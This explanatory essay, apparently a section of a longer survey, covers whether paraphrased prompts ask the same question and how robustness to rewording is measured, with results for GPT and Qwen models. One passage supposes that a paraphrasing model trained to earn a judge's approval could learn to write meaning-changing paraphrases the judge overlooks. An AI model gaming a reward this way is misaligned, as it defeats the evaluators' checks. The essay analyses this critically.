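Converses need more care in questions than in statements. "Google bought YouTube" and "YouTube was sold to Google" describe the same sale, and Bhagat and Hovy count them as paraphrases. But suppose B is A's mother. "Who is A's mother?" and "Who is B's child?" draw on the same fact but ask for different parts of it. If B had a second child, the complete answer to "Who is B's child?" would change and the answer to "Who is A's mother?" would not, so the questions are not paraphrases. "Which woman has A as her child?" is a paraphrase of "Who is A's mother?" because it still asks for the mother, even though it uses the converse relation.

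A model that correctly names B as A's mother but cannot name B's child has failed to use a fact it seemed to have. This weakness doesn't show that its answer about the mother violates question-relative safety, because the model hasn't answered that question falsely.

A good translation can change which answer is correct. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) discusses the English "know how" and its accepted Japanese translation. In an earlier study by Mizumoto, speakers of each language read about someone who has never skied but has learned how from textbooks and videos. Only 19% of the English speakers said this person knows how to ski, compared with 68% of the Japanese speakers. In another story, someone gains the ability to sing well artificially, without training. 79% of the English speakers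 and 17% of the Japanese speakers said this person knows how. A cultural explanation would need two large effects in opposite directions, so Mizumoto and colleagues conclude that the two expressions differ in meaning. That seems the more likely explanation, though two stories are hardly enough to prove it.

Back-translation would not reveal the difference. When Mizumoto and colleagues had DeepL and ChatGPT translate such sentences into the other language and back, they again got sentences about knowing how, with minor deviations. The researchers also gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a story about cycling modelled on the one about singing. With one sampling setting, it answered yes all 20 times in English and no all 20 times in Japanese. One of these answers is false if the two prompts ask the same question, but both may well be right if each expression means what its speakers take it to mean.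 On the skiing story, the model always answered no in both languages, which agrees with most English speakers but disagrees with most Japanese speakers, so perfect consistency across languages can also be a mistake.

### Knowing an answer under one description

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* uses the Superman stories to explain a puzzle Gottlob Frege raised in 1892 about names that refer to the same thing. Lois Lane sincerely says that Superman is strong and that Clark Kent is not, because she doesn't know that they are the same man. If each name contributes only the man himself to what she believes, then she believes both that he is strong and that he isn't. Yet she is not irrational, because she couldn't work out that her colleague is Superman just by thinking carefully.

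Frege's solution was that each name has a sense, a way of presenting its bearer, so the two sentences express different thoughts. One difficulty is that people may associate different senses with the same name. On Frege's view, two prompts might therefore ask the same question for one user and different questions for another.

Language models can be in Lois's position. "When did Mark Twain die?" and "When did Samuel Clemens die?" are about the same man and have the same correct answer, 1910. If all that matters about a name is who it refers to, these are the same question. Shan and ten Cate, however, treat a name as having a fixed reference only when people know who bears it. On their account, the two questions divide up the possibilities differently for anyone who doesn't know that Clemens was Twain.

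Whether Lois knows that Superman is strong depends on which of these views is right. Suppose that "Is Superman strong?" and "Is Clark Kent strong?" are the same question. Lois answers it correctly when asked about Superman, but she could very easily have answered it falsely if someone had used the other name. Her belief would then fail question-relative safety, and she would not know that Superman is strong even after watching him stop a train, which is hard to accept. We could avoid this conclusion by counting two questions, or by saying that her beliefs have different bases, since one comes from seeing Superman in action and the other from working beside Clark Kent.

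A model that gives the right date for Mark Twain's death but the wrong one for Samuel Clemens's may know when Twain died and lack only the fact that the two names refer to the same person. That explanation doesn't work for "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?", because anyone who understands both questions needs no other fact to connect them. Answering only one question in such a pair correctly is the strongest evidence that a model doesn't know the answer.

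In 1950 Benson Mates argued that even swapping synonyms can change whether a report of belief is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications of the Logistic Method* illustrates this with "lawyer" and "attorney". Nobody doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that lawyers are wealthy. But some philosophers doubt that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that attorneys are wealthy, because a person might think that "attorney" means a law student. Replacing "lawyers" with "attorneys" has apparently turned a true statement about what people doubt into a false one.

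Church replied that if the two statements were translated into a language with only one word for lawyers and attorneys, they would become the same sentence, which can't be both true and false. He concluded that the philosophers' doubt is really about English words. Tyler Burge objected that anyone who knows that the word "attorney" applies to exactly the attorneys can turn the doubt about words back into a doubt about lawyers. According to the encyclopedia, this step depends on knowing what "attorney" means in English, but Church never explained how someone who does know English could have the doubt about words.

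For prompts, the dispute matters only when the question is about what somebody believes. "Are lawyers wealthy?" and "Are attorneys wealthy?" are paraphrases by every standard in the table, but they may not be once "Does Jones believe that …" is added to the front of each. Swapping names has a larger effect in such questions. At least on the ordinary view of belief reports, the right answer to "Does Lois believe that Superman is strong?" is yes and the right answer to the same question about Clark Kent is no, so a model that changes its answer here has not made a mistake.

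### Quine's doubt about synonymy

These cases suggest a standard between Church's extremes. Two prompts ask the same question if they have the same presuppositions, the same complete answers settle both, and a competent speaker can see this without learning a further fact or doing part of the task. A change of voice meets this standard, but the questions about Twain and Clemens do not, and neither do the two ways of asking for 9,999.

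The requirement about competent speakers assumes that understanding words is separate from knowing facts, but W. V. Quine doubted that the two can be sharply separated. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, he considers the view that "No bachelor is married" is true by meaning alone, because "bachelor" is a synonym of "unmarried man". He objects that synonymy needs explaining just as much as truth by meaning does.

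The course notes *Quine on the analytic/synthetic distinction* set out a natural explanation of synonymy, on which two expressions are synonyms if swapping them never turns a true sentence into a false one. Quine replied that in a simple enough language "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" would pass this test, since they apply to the same animals. Adding the word "necessarily" to the language would separate them, but one must already understand truth by meaning to understand that word. The same difficulty arises in everyday cases. When someone finds out that woodchucks are whistle-pigs, it is not obvious whether they have learned a word or a fact about animals.

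Two prompts can have the same answer without asking the same question, as "How many legs does a horse have?" and "What is 2 + 2?" do. This is a problem for the reply that a test needs only prompts with the same answer, not synonymous ones. The argument for that reply is that if people who know the subject give the same answer to both prompts, a model that gives two different answers must be wrong at least once.

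Quine's substitute for synonymy is more demanding. According to the encyclopedia entry *Quine, Willard van Orman*, two sentences are stimulus-synonymous for a speaker if the same stimulation would prompt the speaker to assent to both. They are socially stimulus-synonymous if this holds for nearly everyone who speaks the language. Two prompts would meet the social standard if nearly all speakers would accept the same answers to both, whatever they observed. The question about horses would then differ from the sum, because a speaker could come across a five-legged breed.

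This version allows for degrees, which researchers can estimate by asking people. But it still cannot separate meaning from facts that everybody knows. If nearly everyone in a community knew that Clemens was Twain, the two questions about his death would count as the same. Agreement on the answer can therefore show that a model has made an error, but not whether the model has contradicted its own correct answer or only missed a fact that connects the two questions.

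## How people and programs judge whether meaning is kept

Researchers can apply a standard close to Quine's social one by showing people pairs of prompts and asking whether they mean the same thing. But a large test may need thousands of rewordings, so programs usually write them and do most of the checking, and people read only a sample. Both people and programs sometimes miss meaning drift, an unintended change in what a prompt asks. If the meaning has drifted, a model may be right to change its answer.

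### Asking people

Researchers give their judges different criteria for whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two questions "ask the exact same thing", so that either could replace the other without changing the answer. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a program to write difficult paraphrases and told judges to reject any that added, removed or changed a key entity, relation or condition, or that changed the point of the question.

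In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) studied agents, programs that carry out tasks step by step, in a simulated house. Their judges decided whether a reworded instruction gave the agent the same task as the original. Chataigner and colleagues built AUGMENT, a system that writes paraphrases of a chosen kind and filters out the bad ones. They counted a paraphrase as valid only if it kept the meaning, sounded natural and made just the intended kind of change.

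| Study | What the judges decided | Judges | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues | Do the two questions ask the exact same thing? | 5 in all | About 1,250 | People agreed with the programs on 92.4–98.0% of pairs |
| Yu and colleagues | Are the intent and the facts the same, with nothing added, removed or changed? | At least 3 per pair | 500 | People accepted 83%, counting one paraphrase per question |
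| Kim and colleagues, household tasks | Does the paraphrase set an identical task? | 3 | 328 | 289 unanimous approvals, 39 split votes |
| Kim and colleagues, science tasks | Would the agent be performing the same task? | 3 others | 145 | 137 unanimous approvals, 8 split votes |
| Chataigner and colleagues | Is it the right kind of change, natural, and the same in meaning? | 2, and a third for ties | 4,452 | Agreement from very weak to very strong, depending on the kind of change |

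The question judges are asked affects which pairs pass. Kim and colleagues count "is the book in the sidetable yet?" as a paraphrase of "put a book in sidetable", because a helpful listener would take it as a request. Judges deciding whether the two prompts ask the exact same thing would surely reject the pair, since only the question can be answered with a plain "no".

Raw percentages of agreement can also mislead. Suppose two judges each accept 90% of pairs at random and reject the rest. Both accept 81% of the pairs and both reject 1%, so they agree on 82% without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

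$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the two random judges would get 0. Researchers commonly want at least 0.61. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for three or more judges.

Kim and colleagues drew their 328 pairs from 6,554 reworded household instructions, covering all 29 kinds of rewording in the set. The three judges worked separately and finished before any agent ran on the instructions. All three accepted 289 pairs. One judge objected to 35 of the other 39 pairs, and two judges objected to the remaining four. Kim and colleagues then compared all 39 pairs with a list of the objects in the simulated house. They ruled 30 equivalent and 8 ambiguous about which object was meant, and counted one as a failure because it replaced "fork" with "tine", which is only part of a fork. By this count 319 pairs (97.3%) kept their meaning, compared with 324 (98.8%)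 by majority vote.

These percentages are high, but the votes give a Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.05, because the judges' 43 objections hardly ever fell on the same pair. The low kappa doesn't mean the paraphrases were bad, since judges have little to agree about beyond chance when almost every pair is good. But the votes are weak evidence that people can reliably spot the few bad pairs, and the researchers who settled the disputes had built the test themselves.

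All nine doubtful pairs came from swapping one word for another, as in "love apple" for "tomato" and "cackleberry" for "egg". Both substitutes are real names, though rarely used now, and Kim and colleagues deliberately kept them in the test. An agent that fails to fetch a cackleberry may only be missing the fact that the word means "egg", like a model that doesn't know that Clemens was Twain.

In the study of science tasks, Kim and colleagues ruled seven of the eight disputed pairs equivalent. In the eighth, "jam sandwich" had become "sandwich", so the paraphrase no longer specified what the agent should make. In three of the disputed pairs, the object did not change. In one of these, the instruction to find out whether a paper clip conducts electricity became a remark that this "remains a mystery", and one judge did not take it as an instruction.

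Chataigner and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 reword short scenes from a test of social bias. Their three annotators agreed well on changes of preposition and formal style (kappa of at least 0.75), less well on rewordings in African American English (0.45 to 0.59, depending on which model wrote them), and poorly on synonyms (0.16 to 0.23). Most of the disputes were about whether a sentence sounded natural, so the low figures don't show that people can't tell whether meaning has changed. Two of the annotators were not native speakers of English and none was an expert on the dialect, which probably lowered agreement further.

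Some disputes did concern meaning. In one scene, two people "had both missed a lot of work lately," and the paraphrase changed "missed" to "avoided." One annotator accepted the change and the other did not. The objection seems right, because avoiding work is a choice and someone can miss work through illness.

A rewording can also keep the content but lose something else that matters. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) had a language model reword the reasoning that other models write before answering, and checked the meaning of 100 rewordings against the originals by hand. The rewordings tended to drop remarks such as "wait" and "let me check", and models that continued from them did worse. A judge who compared only the mathematics in the two versions would miss this loss.

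### Translating a question and translating it back

Back-translation produces paraphrases without instructions about style or grammar. A program translates "What is the capital of Australia?" into French as "Quelle est la capitale de l'Australie ?" and then back into English, perhaps as "What is Australia's capital?" The wording changes because the French sentence has more than one natural English translation, and the program might not choose the one the user typed. Translating through other languages gives more candidates.

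Translating a sentence into another language and back often returns the original sentence, which is useless as a paraphrase. Using a more distant language makes this less likely but increases the risk that the meaning will change, especially when that language lacks a distinction that English makes. Spanish uses "dedo" for both fingers and toes, so "How many toes does an ostrich have?" becomes "¿Cuántos dedos tiene un avestruz?", which a careless translator may turn into a question about an ostrich's fingers. In Turkish, "When did she become prime minister?" is "Ne zaman başbakan oldu?", which does not specify the person's sex, so the English may come back with "he". In a conversation about two prime ministers, that could change the correct answer.

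Back-translation produces candidate paraphrases but does not show that they keep the original meaning. Even if the original sentence comes back unchanged, the intermediate translation may have meant something else. For example, the English and Japanese expressions for "know how" each came back unchanged when translated into the other language and back, although speakers of the two languages apply them to different cases. A person or a program still has to compare each new English question with the original.

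### Comparing sentences as vectors

The cheapest automatic comparison uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes from a text. Training adjusts the model so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For vectors $u$ and $v$, the usual score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

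The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The researcher chooses a cutoff (0.75 in AUGMENT) and discards every paraphrase that scores below it.

Swapped roles are a typical problem. "Who taught Aristotle?" and "Who did Aristotle teach?" use nearly the same words, but Plato is the answer to the first and Alexander the Great is an answer to the second. A simple program that averages a fixed vector for each word would give the same result for "Plato taught Aristotle" and "Aristotle taught Plato", because an average does not depend on order. Newer models adjust each word's vector to its context, so they can distinguish the two sentences, but the shared words still tend to keep the similarity score high. An added "not" or a changed date can go undetected in the same way.

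Good paraphrases that change most of the words can also score too low. In one of AUGMENT's scenes, two people at a job interview "got some challenging math questions" and one of them "completely bombed". In a formal version, they encountered "challenging mathematical problems" and one was "unsuccessful in that section". The annotators accepted this version, but the filter rejected it because its score was below 0.75. Lowering the cutoff would keep more good paraphrases but also more bad ones, because the score depends on shared topic and vocabulary as well as on meaning.

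### Testing entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Ann beat Beth in the final" entails "Ann beat Beth", but the shorter sentence does not entail the longer one, because Ann may have beaten Beth in some other match. Because entailment can hold in only one direction, it is more useful than similarity for catching added and missing details.

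An entailment classifier is a model trained on a very large number of sentence pairs that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. It reads texts $A$ and $B$ together and computes a raw score for each label, here $z_e$, $z_c$ and $z_n$. It then turns the scores into three probabilities that add up to 1. The probability that $A$ entails $B$ is

$$P(A\Rightarrow B)=\frac{e^{z_e}}{e^{z_e}+e^{z_c}+e^{z_n}}$$

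The bidirectional entailment test accepts two texts as equivalent when each is judged to follow from the other. With a threshold $\tau$, both $P(A\Rightarrow B)$ and $P(B\Rightarrow A)$ must be at least $\tau$. For the two sentences about Ann, a classifier might give a probability of 0.97 that the longer entails the shorter and 0.10 for the reverse. A test in the first direction alone would accept the pair, even though the shorter sentence omits the detail about the final.

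Whether a doubtful pair is accepted depends on the threshold. A pair that scores 0.93 in one direction and 0.60 in the other passes at 0.5 and fails at 0.75. Raising the threshold usually removes more paraphrases that change the meaning, but it also removes sound ones that are unlike the classifier's training data. The classifier's probabilities may be too high or too low, so a threshold of 0.75 does not mean that three quarters of the accepted pairs are equivalent. These classifiers also tend to rely on shared words, so, like embedding comparisons, they can accept pairs of sentences with swapped roles.

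Questions fit this test awkwardly because they are neither true nor false, so one question cannot entail another in the ordinary sense. Logicians do define entailment between questions, but people who label pairs of statements have not been applying that definition. The classifier can process any text, so it still returns three probabilities for a pair of questions, but it is much less clear what they measure. They may well track whether the questions mean the same thing, but only a comparison with human judgements can show that.

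We could try to avoid the problem by turning each question into a statement that includes its answer, but this can hide which part of a fact the question asks for. If B is A's mother, "Who is A's mother?" becomes "B is A's mother" and "Who is B's child?" becomes "A is B's child". The first statement entails the second, but the second doesn't entail the first, only because B could be A's father. If it is clear that B is a woman, the two statements entail each other, although the questions are not paraphrases. It works better to leave a blank in place of the answer. "X is A's mother" and "X is B's child" describe different people, so they don't entail each other, whereas "X is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital is X" do.

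Entailment tests suit answers better than questions. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, uses them to measure how uncertain a model is. A program samples several answers to one prompt, reads each answer together with the question, and groups the answers that entail each other. If $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$H=-\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$$

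Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital ten times and answers "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" twice each and "Sydney" four times. Counting every wording separately gives an entropy of 1.33. Grouping the answers by meaning leaves six for Canberra and four for Sydney, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.67. The lower figure is a better measure of the model's uncertainty, since the model is undecided between two cities, not four answers. But semantic entropy is calculated from repeated answers to the same prompt, so it can be zero even if the model would answer a paraphrase differently.

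### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can also judge whether two prompts mean the same thing. Faghih and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini whether the two questions were interchangeable, had the same implications and assumptions, and could get the same answer, allowing only "YES" or "NO" as a reply. Asking about assumptions directs the model to presuppositions, such as the false one that Australia's capital moved from Sydney.

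Yu and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to find the core query in the paraphrase, reject the pair if the paraphrase added a condition or changed a key fact, and otherwise check that the original intent remained. "What is the capital and largest city of Australia?" should fail as a paraphrase of the question about the capital, because it adds a condition that Canberra doesn't meet.

DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% of 790 paraphrases, counting one per question. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B accepted 83.7% and 85.8% of the same paraphrases, and people accepted 83% on a sample of 100 questions. These rates are close, but Yu and colleagues do not report how often the judges agreed on individual pairs. If one judge rejects 13 pairs out of 100 and another rejects 17, they may disagree on as few as 4 pairs or as many as 30.

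Their method may also train the paraphrasing program to write faulty paraphrases that the judge accepts. In the last stage of training, the program earns a reward only if the judge accepts a paraphrase and another model then answers it wrongly. A paraphrase that changes the question in a way the judge overlooks can earn this reward as easily as a sound one. The human study is only partly reassuring, because its 500 pairs came from randomly chosen questions, and faulty paraphrases are probably more common among the pairs on which a model's answer went wrong.

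A judge's verdict can also depend on the wording of its instructions. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with five models and a range of judging tasks. For each instruction, they used the original and four rewordings, and measured how well a model's verdicts agreed across the five versions. In the task most relevant to paraphrase, the models rated from 1 to 5 how much information two texts shared. Agreement on this task, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-VL to 0.54 for GPT-4o.

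Random variation does not explain this. When Subasic and colleagues ran the models five times with unchanged instructions, kappa was 0.89 across their tasks. Ten people they hired to follow the reworded instructions had a kappa of 0.80. The study reports the models' overall kappa under rewording inconsistently, as 0.24 in the text and 0.40 in a table, but both figures are far below the human one.

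Some of the models' inconsistency may have been justified, though. Three other people rated how far pairs of these instructions required the same task, and their average rating was 76 out of 100. In one version the models had to judge whether a reply was "understandable", and in another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal explanation could be understandable without being easy to comprehend. Agreeing on a five-point scale is also harder than agreeing on a yes or no, although the models were no more consistent on the study's yes-or-no tasks.

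Subasic and colleagues got steadier results by combining the verdicts from several versions of an instruction. For a paraphrase test, this means asking the judge about each pair more than once, in different words. Choosing instructions with similar embeddings would not have made the verdicts steadier, because the versions already had an average similarity of 0.93 and the more similar ones did not produce more consistent verdicts.

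### How closely a filter matches people

AUGMENT allows a direct comparison between programs and people because Chataigner and colleagues ran its automatic filter on paraphrases their annotators had judged. The filter combines three checks. The first requires an embedding score above 0.75. The second requires that a small language model not predict the paraphrase much less well than the original, which is a rough test of whether the paraphrase sounds natural. The third depends on the kind of change. For example, one program detects passive sentences.

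In the table below, precision is the share of paraphrases accepted by the filter that people also judged valid, and recall is the share of paraphrases people judged valid that the filter also accepted. The ranges cover the results for the two models that wrote the paraphrases.

| Kind of change | Kappa between annotators | Valid according to people | Filter's precision | Filter's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
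| Formal style | 0.75–0.79 | 89–92% | 93% | 90% |
| Prepositions | 0.76–0.92 | 65–82% | 89% | 91% |
| African American English | 0.45–0.59 | 72–76% | 83% | 76% |
| Synonyms | 0.16–0.23 | 62–77% | 67% | 91% |
| Active or passive voice | 0.33–0.51 | 33–39% | 43% | 72% |

The filter's 93% precision for formal style is only slightly better than the roughly 90% it would have had by accepting everything, since people found about 90% of the formal paraphrases valid to begin with. For synonyms, accepting everything would have done at least as well as the filter. The filter helped most with prepositions, where a program can easily list the words that changed and check what kind of words they are.

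A paraphrase could fail because it changed the meaning, sounded unnatural or made the wrong kind of change, so the 43% for changes of voice does not mean that the other 57% all changed the meaning. When people rejected a change of voice, meaning was the reason in only 17% to 31% of cases. If the same proportions hold for the bad paraphrases that passed the filter, roughly 10% to 18% of all the accepted changes of voice had a different meaning, which is still too many for a test that treats every changed answer as the model's mistake.

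Many of the other errors were unwanted synonyms and sentences left in the active voice, both of which the two models tended to produce. In one case, "trying out" for a football team became "auditioning" and the sentence stayed active. The filter could detect whether a sentence had become passive, but it often missed unwanted synonyms in the passive sentences. For African American English, the check on naturalness did the most harm. Chataigner and colleagues suspect that the small language model was biased against features of the dialect and so marked good sentences as unnatural.

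These figures may make the filter look somewhat better than it is, because Chataigner and colleagues chose the cutoffs that best matched the human annotations. The human annotations are also unreliable for synonyms. If two annotators hardly agree beyond chance on which paraphrases are valid, no program can closely match both.

### Putting several checks together

Since each method makes different mistakes, Faghih and colleagues apply several in a row and discard any paraphrase that fails one of them. GPT-4.1-mini writes the candidates, with a hint about structure, such as reordering the clauses, or tone, such as being polite. A program then divides the number of words the candidate shares with the original by the length of the shorter text, and the result must be below 0.8. "What's the capital of Australia?" shares four of its five words with the original, if "what's" counts as a single word,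 so it scores exactly 0.8 and is discarded as a near-copy. "Could you tell me which city is Australia's capital?" passes easily.

GPT-4.1-mini next judges whether the candidate asks the same thing as the original. Finally, an entailment classifier tests whether each question entails the other, with a threshold of 0.75. The classifier is a useful second check because GPT-4.1-mini also writes the paraphrases and may fail to detect errors in them.

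The limit on shared words matters because a program can keep the meaning by changing very little. Yu and colleagues measured this by comparing paraphrases from several models. Their judge accepted 98% of Qwen3-4B's paraphrases, but many were close copies, and the average diversity score was 0.40. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.90 for diversity, but the judge accepted only 65% of its paraphrases. DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, did well on both measures, with 96% accepted and a diversity score of 0.88. A high acceptance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the wording changed.

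Five annotators checked the work of Faghih and colleagues and agreed with the programs on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on 96.9% from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Agreement was lower for mathematics, at 94.6% for competition problems and 92.4% for school word problems, possibly because a word problem contains more quantities and conditions that a rewording can change.

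These are raw percentages, and Faghih and colleagues do not report how well the annotators agreed. They say the result confirms that the paraphrases they kept preserve meaning. If the annotators saw only pairs that the programs had accepted, the figures show how many accepted paraphrases preserve meaning, but not how many good ones the programs rejected.

Faghih and colleagues also tried adding a second language model as a judge and keeping only the paraphrases that both accepted. Agreement with people on the school problems rose to about 97.7%. The average number of paraphrases per problem fell from 8.44 to 7.30 with GPT-5 as the second judge, and to 4.37 with GPT-5.4-mini, which rejected almost half of what GPT-4.1-mini had passed. People had accepted about 92% of the pairs they checked, so by their standard most of GPT-5.4-mini's rejections must have been mistakes.

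## How stability across wordings is measured

Researchers give the model each paraphrase of a question and grade every answer, so each question has several grades. There are several reasonable ways to combine these grades, and the same answers can make a model look very stable or quite unreliable depending on which one researchers use.

### One question in six wordings

Suppose someone asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?" and then asks it again in five other wordings. The model answers "Canberra" to five of the six wordings and "Sydney" to the other.

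Number the wordings of question $i$ from 0 to $k_i$, with 0 for the original. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers wording $j$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For a test of $N$ questions, accuracy can then mean at least four things:

$$A_{\text{orig}}=\frac1N\sum_i c_{i0}\qquad\qquad A_{\text{avg}}=\frac1N\sum_i\frac{1}{k_i+1}\sum_{j=0}^{k_i}c_{ij}$$

$$A_{\text{strict}}=\frac1N\sum_i\min_j c_{ij}\qquad\qquad A_{\text{any}}=\frac1N\sum_i\max_j c_{ij}$$

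Most tests report accuracy on the original wording. Average accuracy over paraphrases estimates how often the model would be right if users picked wordings at random. This average includes the original wording. Strict accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly in every tested wording, and at-least-one accuracy is the share it answers correctly in one or more.

The remaining measures compare the original with the majority. Let $g_{ij}$ be the grade for wording $j$, which may be correct, wrong or an abstention, and let $m_i$ be the most common grade for question $i$. Majority-vote accuracy and the mismatch rate are

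$$A_{\text{maj}}=\frac1N\sum_i \mathbb{1}[m_i=\text{correct}]\qquad\qquad M=\frac1N\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g_{i0}\neq m_i]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A flip is a change from a correct to an incorrect answer, or the reverse, when only the wording changes. Faghih and colleagues compare the original with the majority here too, and report a separate flip rate for each direction:

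$$F_{\text{lost}}=P(m_i\neq\text{correct}\mid g_{i0}=\text{correct})\qquad F_{\text{gained}}=P(m_i=\text{correct}\mid g_{i0}\neq\text{correct})$$

The table applies these measures to the single question about Australia. The results depend on whether the model answered "Sydney" to a paraphrase or to the original wording.

| Measure | "Sydney" to a paraphrase | "Sydney" to the original |
|---|---|---|
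| Accuracy on the original wording | 1 | 0 |
| Average accuracy | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Strict accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| At-least-one accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Mismatch | 0 | 1 |
| Flip between original and majority | None | Wrong to correct |
| Do any two grades conflict? | Yes | Yes |

If the only error is on a paraphrase, the mismatch and flip rates don't count it, because the majority still agrees with the original. Strict accuracy counts it, but gives the model a 0, the same score as for six wrong answers. Strict accuracy is the closest of these measures to safety, though whether one failure should count for so much is a question for later. Yu and colleagues use a related measure. Among the questions that a model answers correctly in the original wording, they count the share on which it gets at least one of five paraphrases wrong.

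Strict accuracy also depends on how many wordings the researchers try. Adding a wording can lower it but never raise it, and the reverse holds for at-least-one accuracy. If a model had an independent 95% chance of being right on each wording, its strict accuracy would be 74% with six wordings and 60% with ten. Strict accuracies are therefore not comparable between studies that use different numbers of wordings.

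### Thirteen models on four sets of questions

Faghih and colleagues calculated all these measures for 13 models. Four were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. The other nine were open models, including six sizes of Qwen 3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights (written 0.6B and 32B). The researchers randomly sampled 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 school word problems from GSM8K and 152 competition problems from MATH-500.

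The models answered without multiple-choice options and with deterministic decoding. On the two factual sets, four language models graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A grade counted only if at least three of them, including GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, agreed on it. On the two mathematical sets, the researchers converted numerical answers to a standard form before comparing them, so that 0.25 and 1/4 counted as the same.

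Average accuracy over paraphrases was usually within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording. The largest difference was 7.3 points, for Qwen-3 1.7B on MATH-500. Individual questions were much less stable, with a mismatch rate of up to about 23% and conflicting grades in up to 47% of paraphrase sets. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 and the smallest model, in percent.

| Model and question set | Original | Average | Majority | Strict | At least one | Mismatch | Sets with conflicting grades |
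|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 25.0 | 49.2 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 58.5 | 85.7 | 9.1 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 93.6 | 70.0 or 87.2 | 96.5 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 84.6 or 88.1 | 96.5 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, SimpleQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, TruthfulQA | 20.4 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 8.5 | 43.1 | 21.9 | 41.1 |
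| Qwen-3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7 | 58.3 | 60.3 | 22.2 or 46.1 | 87.1 | 17.7 | 47.6 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, MATH-500 | 58.9 | 55.4 | 54.3 | 38.0 or 47.3 | 76.7 | 23.3 | 27.1 |

The study gives two values for strict accuracy on the mathematical sets in different places. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, they are 87.2% and 70.0%. The lower value is more likely to be right. If the model had solved 87.2% of the problems in every wording, at most 12.8% of the sets could contain conflicting grades, but the study reports 15.1%.

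Accuracy can stay the same while many answers change, because gains and losses cancel out. For example, Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both on the original wordings and by majority vote, but it lost 22 of its 65 correct answers and gained 22 others (counts calculated from the percentages). On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 lost about 45 correct answers and gained about 46.

Faghih and colleagues use this two-way movement to argue that memorised test questions can't be the whole explanation, because a model that had only memorised the original wordings should mostly lose correct answers when the wording changes. They add that apparent memorisation in other tests may partly be sensitivity to wording.

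### Mismatches that are not errors

On the factual sets, a mismatch can also be a change between a wrong answer and an abstention. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate of 13.9% on SimpleQA corresponds to about 145 questions. About 91 of them changed between correct and not correct, and on the other 54 or so the model gave a wrong answer in one case and abstained in the other. Qwen-3 0.6B got nothing right on SimpleQA, either in the original wording or by majority vote, so none of its mismatches involved a correct answer.

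The flip rates have the same problem, since they count a change from a correct answer to an abstention as a lost answer. GPT-4o lost 31.9% of its correct answers on SimpleQA. Over all the paraphrases, though, its wrong answers fell from 24.4% to 19.1% and its abstentions rose from 55.8% to 63.6%, so it evidently became more cautious. Many of the lost answers may have become abstentions rather than false answers. Strict accuracy also counts abstentions as failures, so on these two sets it understates how often a model avoids false answers.

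The mathematical sets had no separate grade for abstention, so changes there are easier to interpret. Strong models had fewer of them. Faghih and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's results on the original GSM8K problems with its majority result across paraphrases. Only 1.9% of its correct answers became wrong, while 22.4% of its wrong answers became correct, though that was only about 13 problems.

### Model size and step-by-step reasoning

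The Qwen 3 models let us compare sizes within one family. They can also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and Faghih and colleagues tested each size with and without this reasoning. The table shows the mismatch rates in percent, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Size | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.1 → 28.4 | 21.9 → 20.0 | 17.7 → 12.5 | 23.3 → 11.5 |
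| 1.7B | 21.8 → 13.7 | 23.1 → 17.7 | 11.4 → 7.2 | 11.9 → 1.6 |
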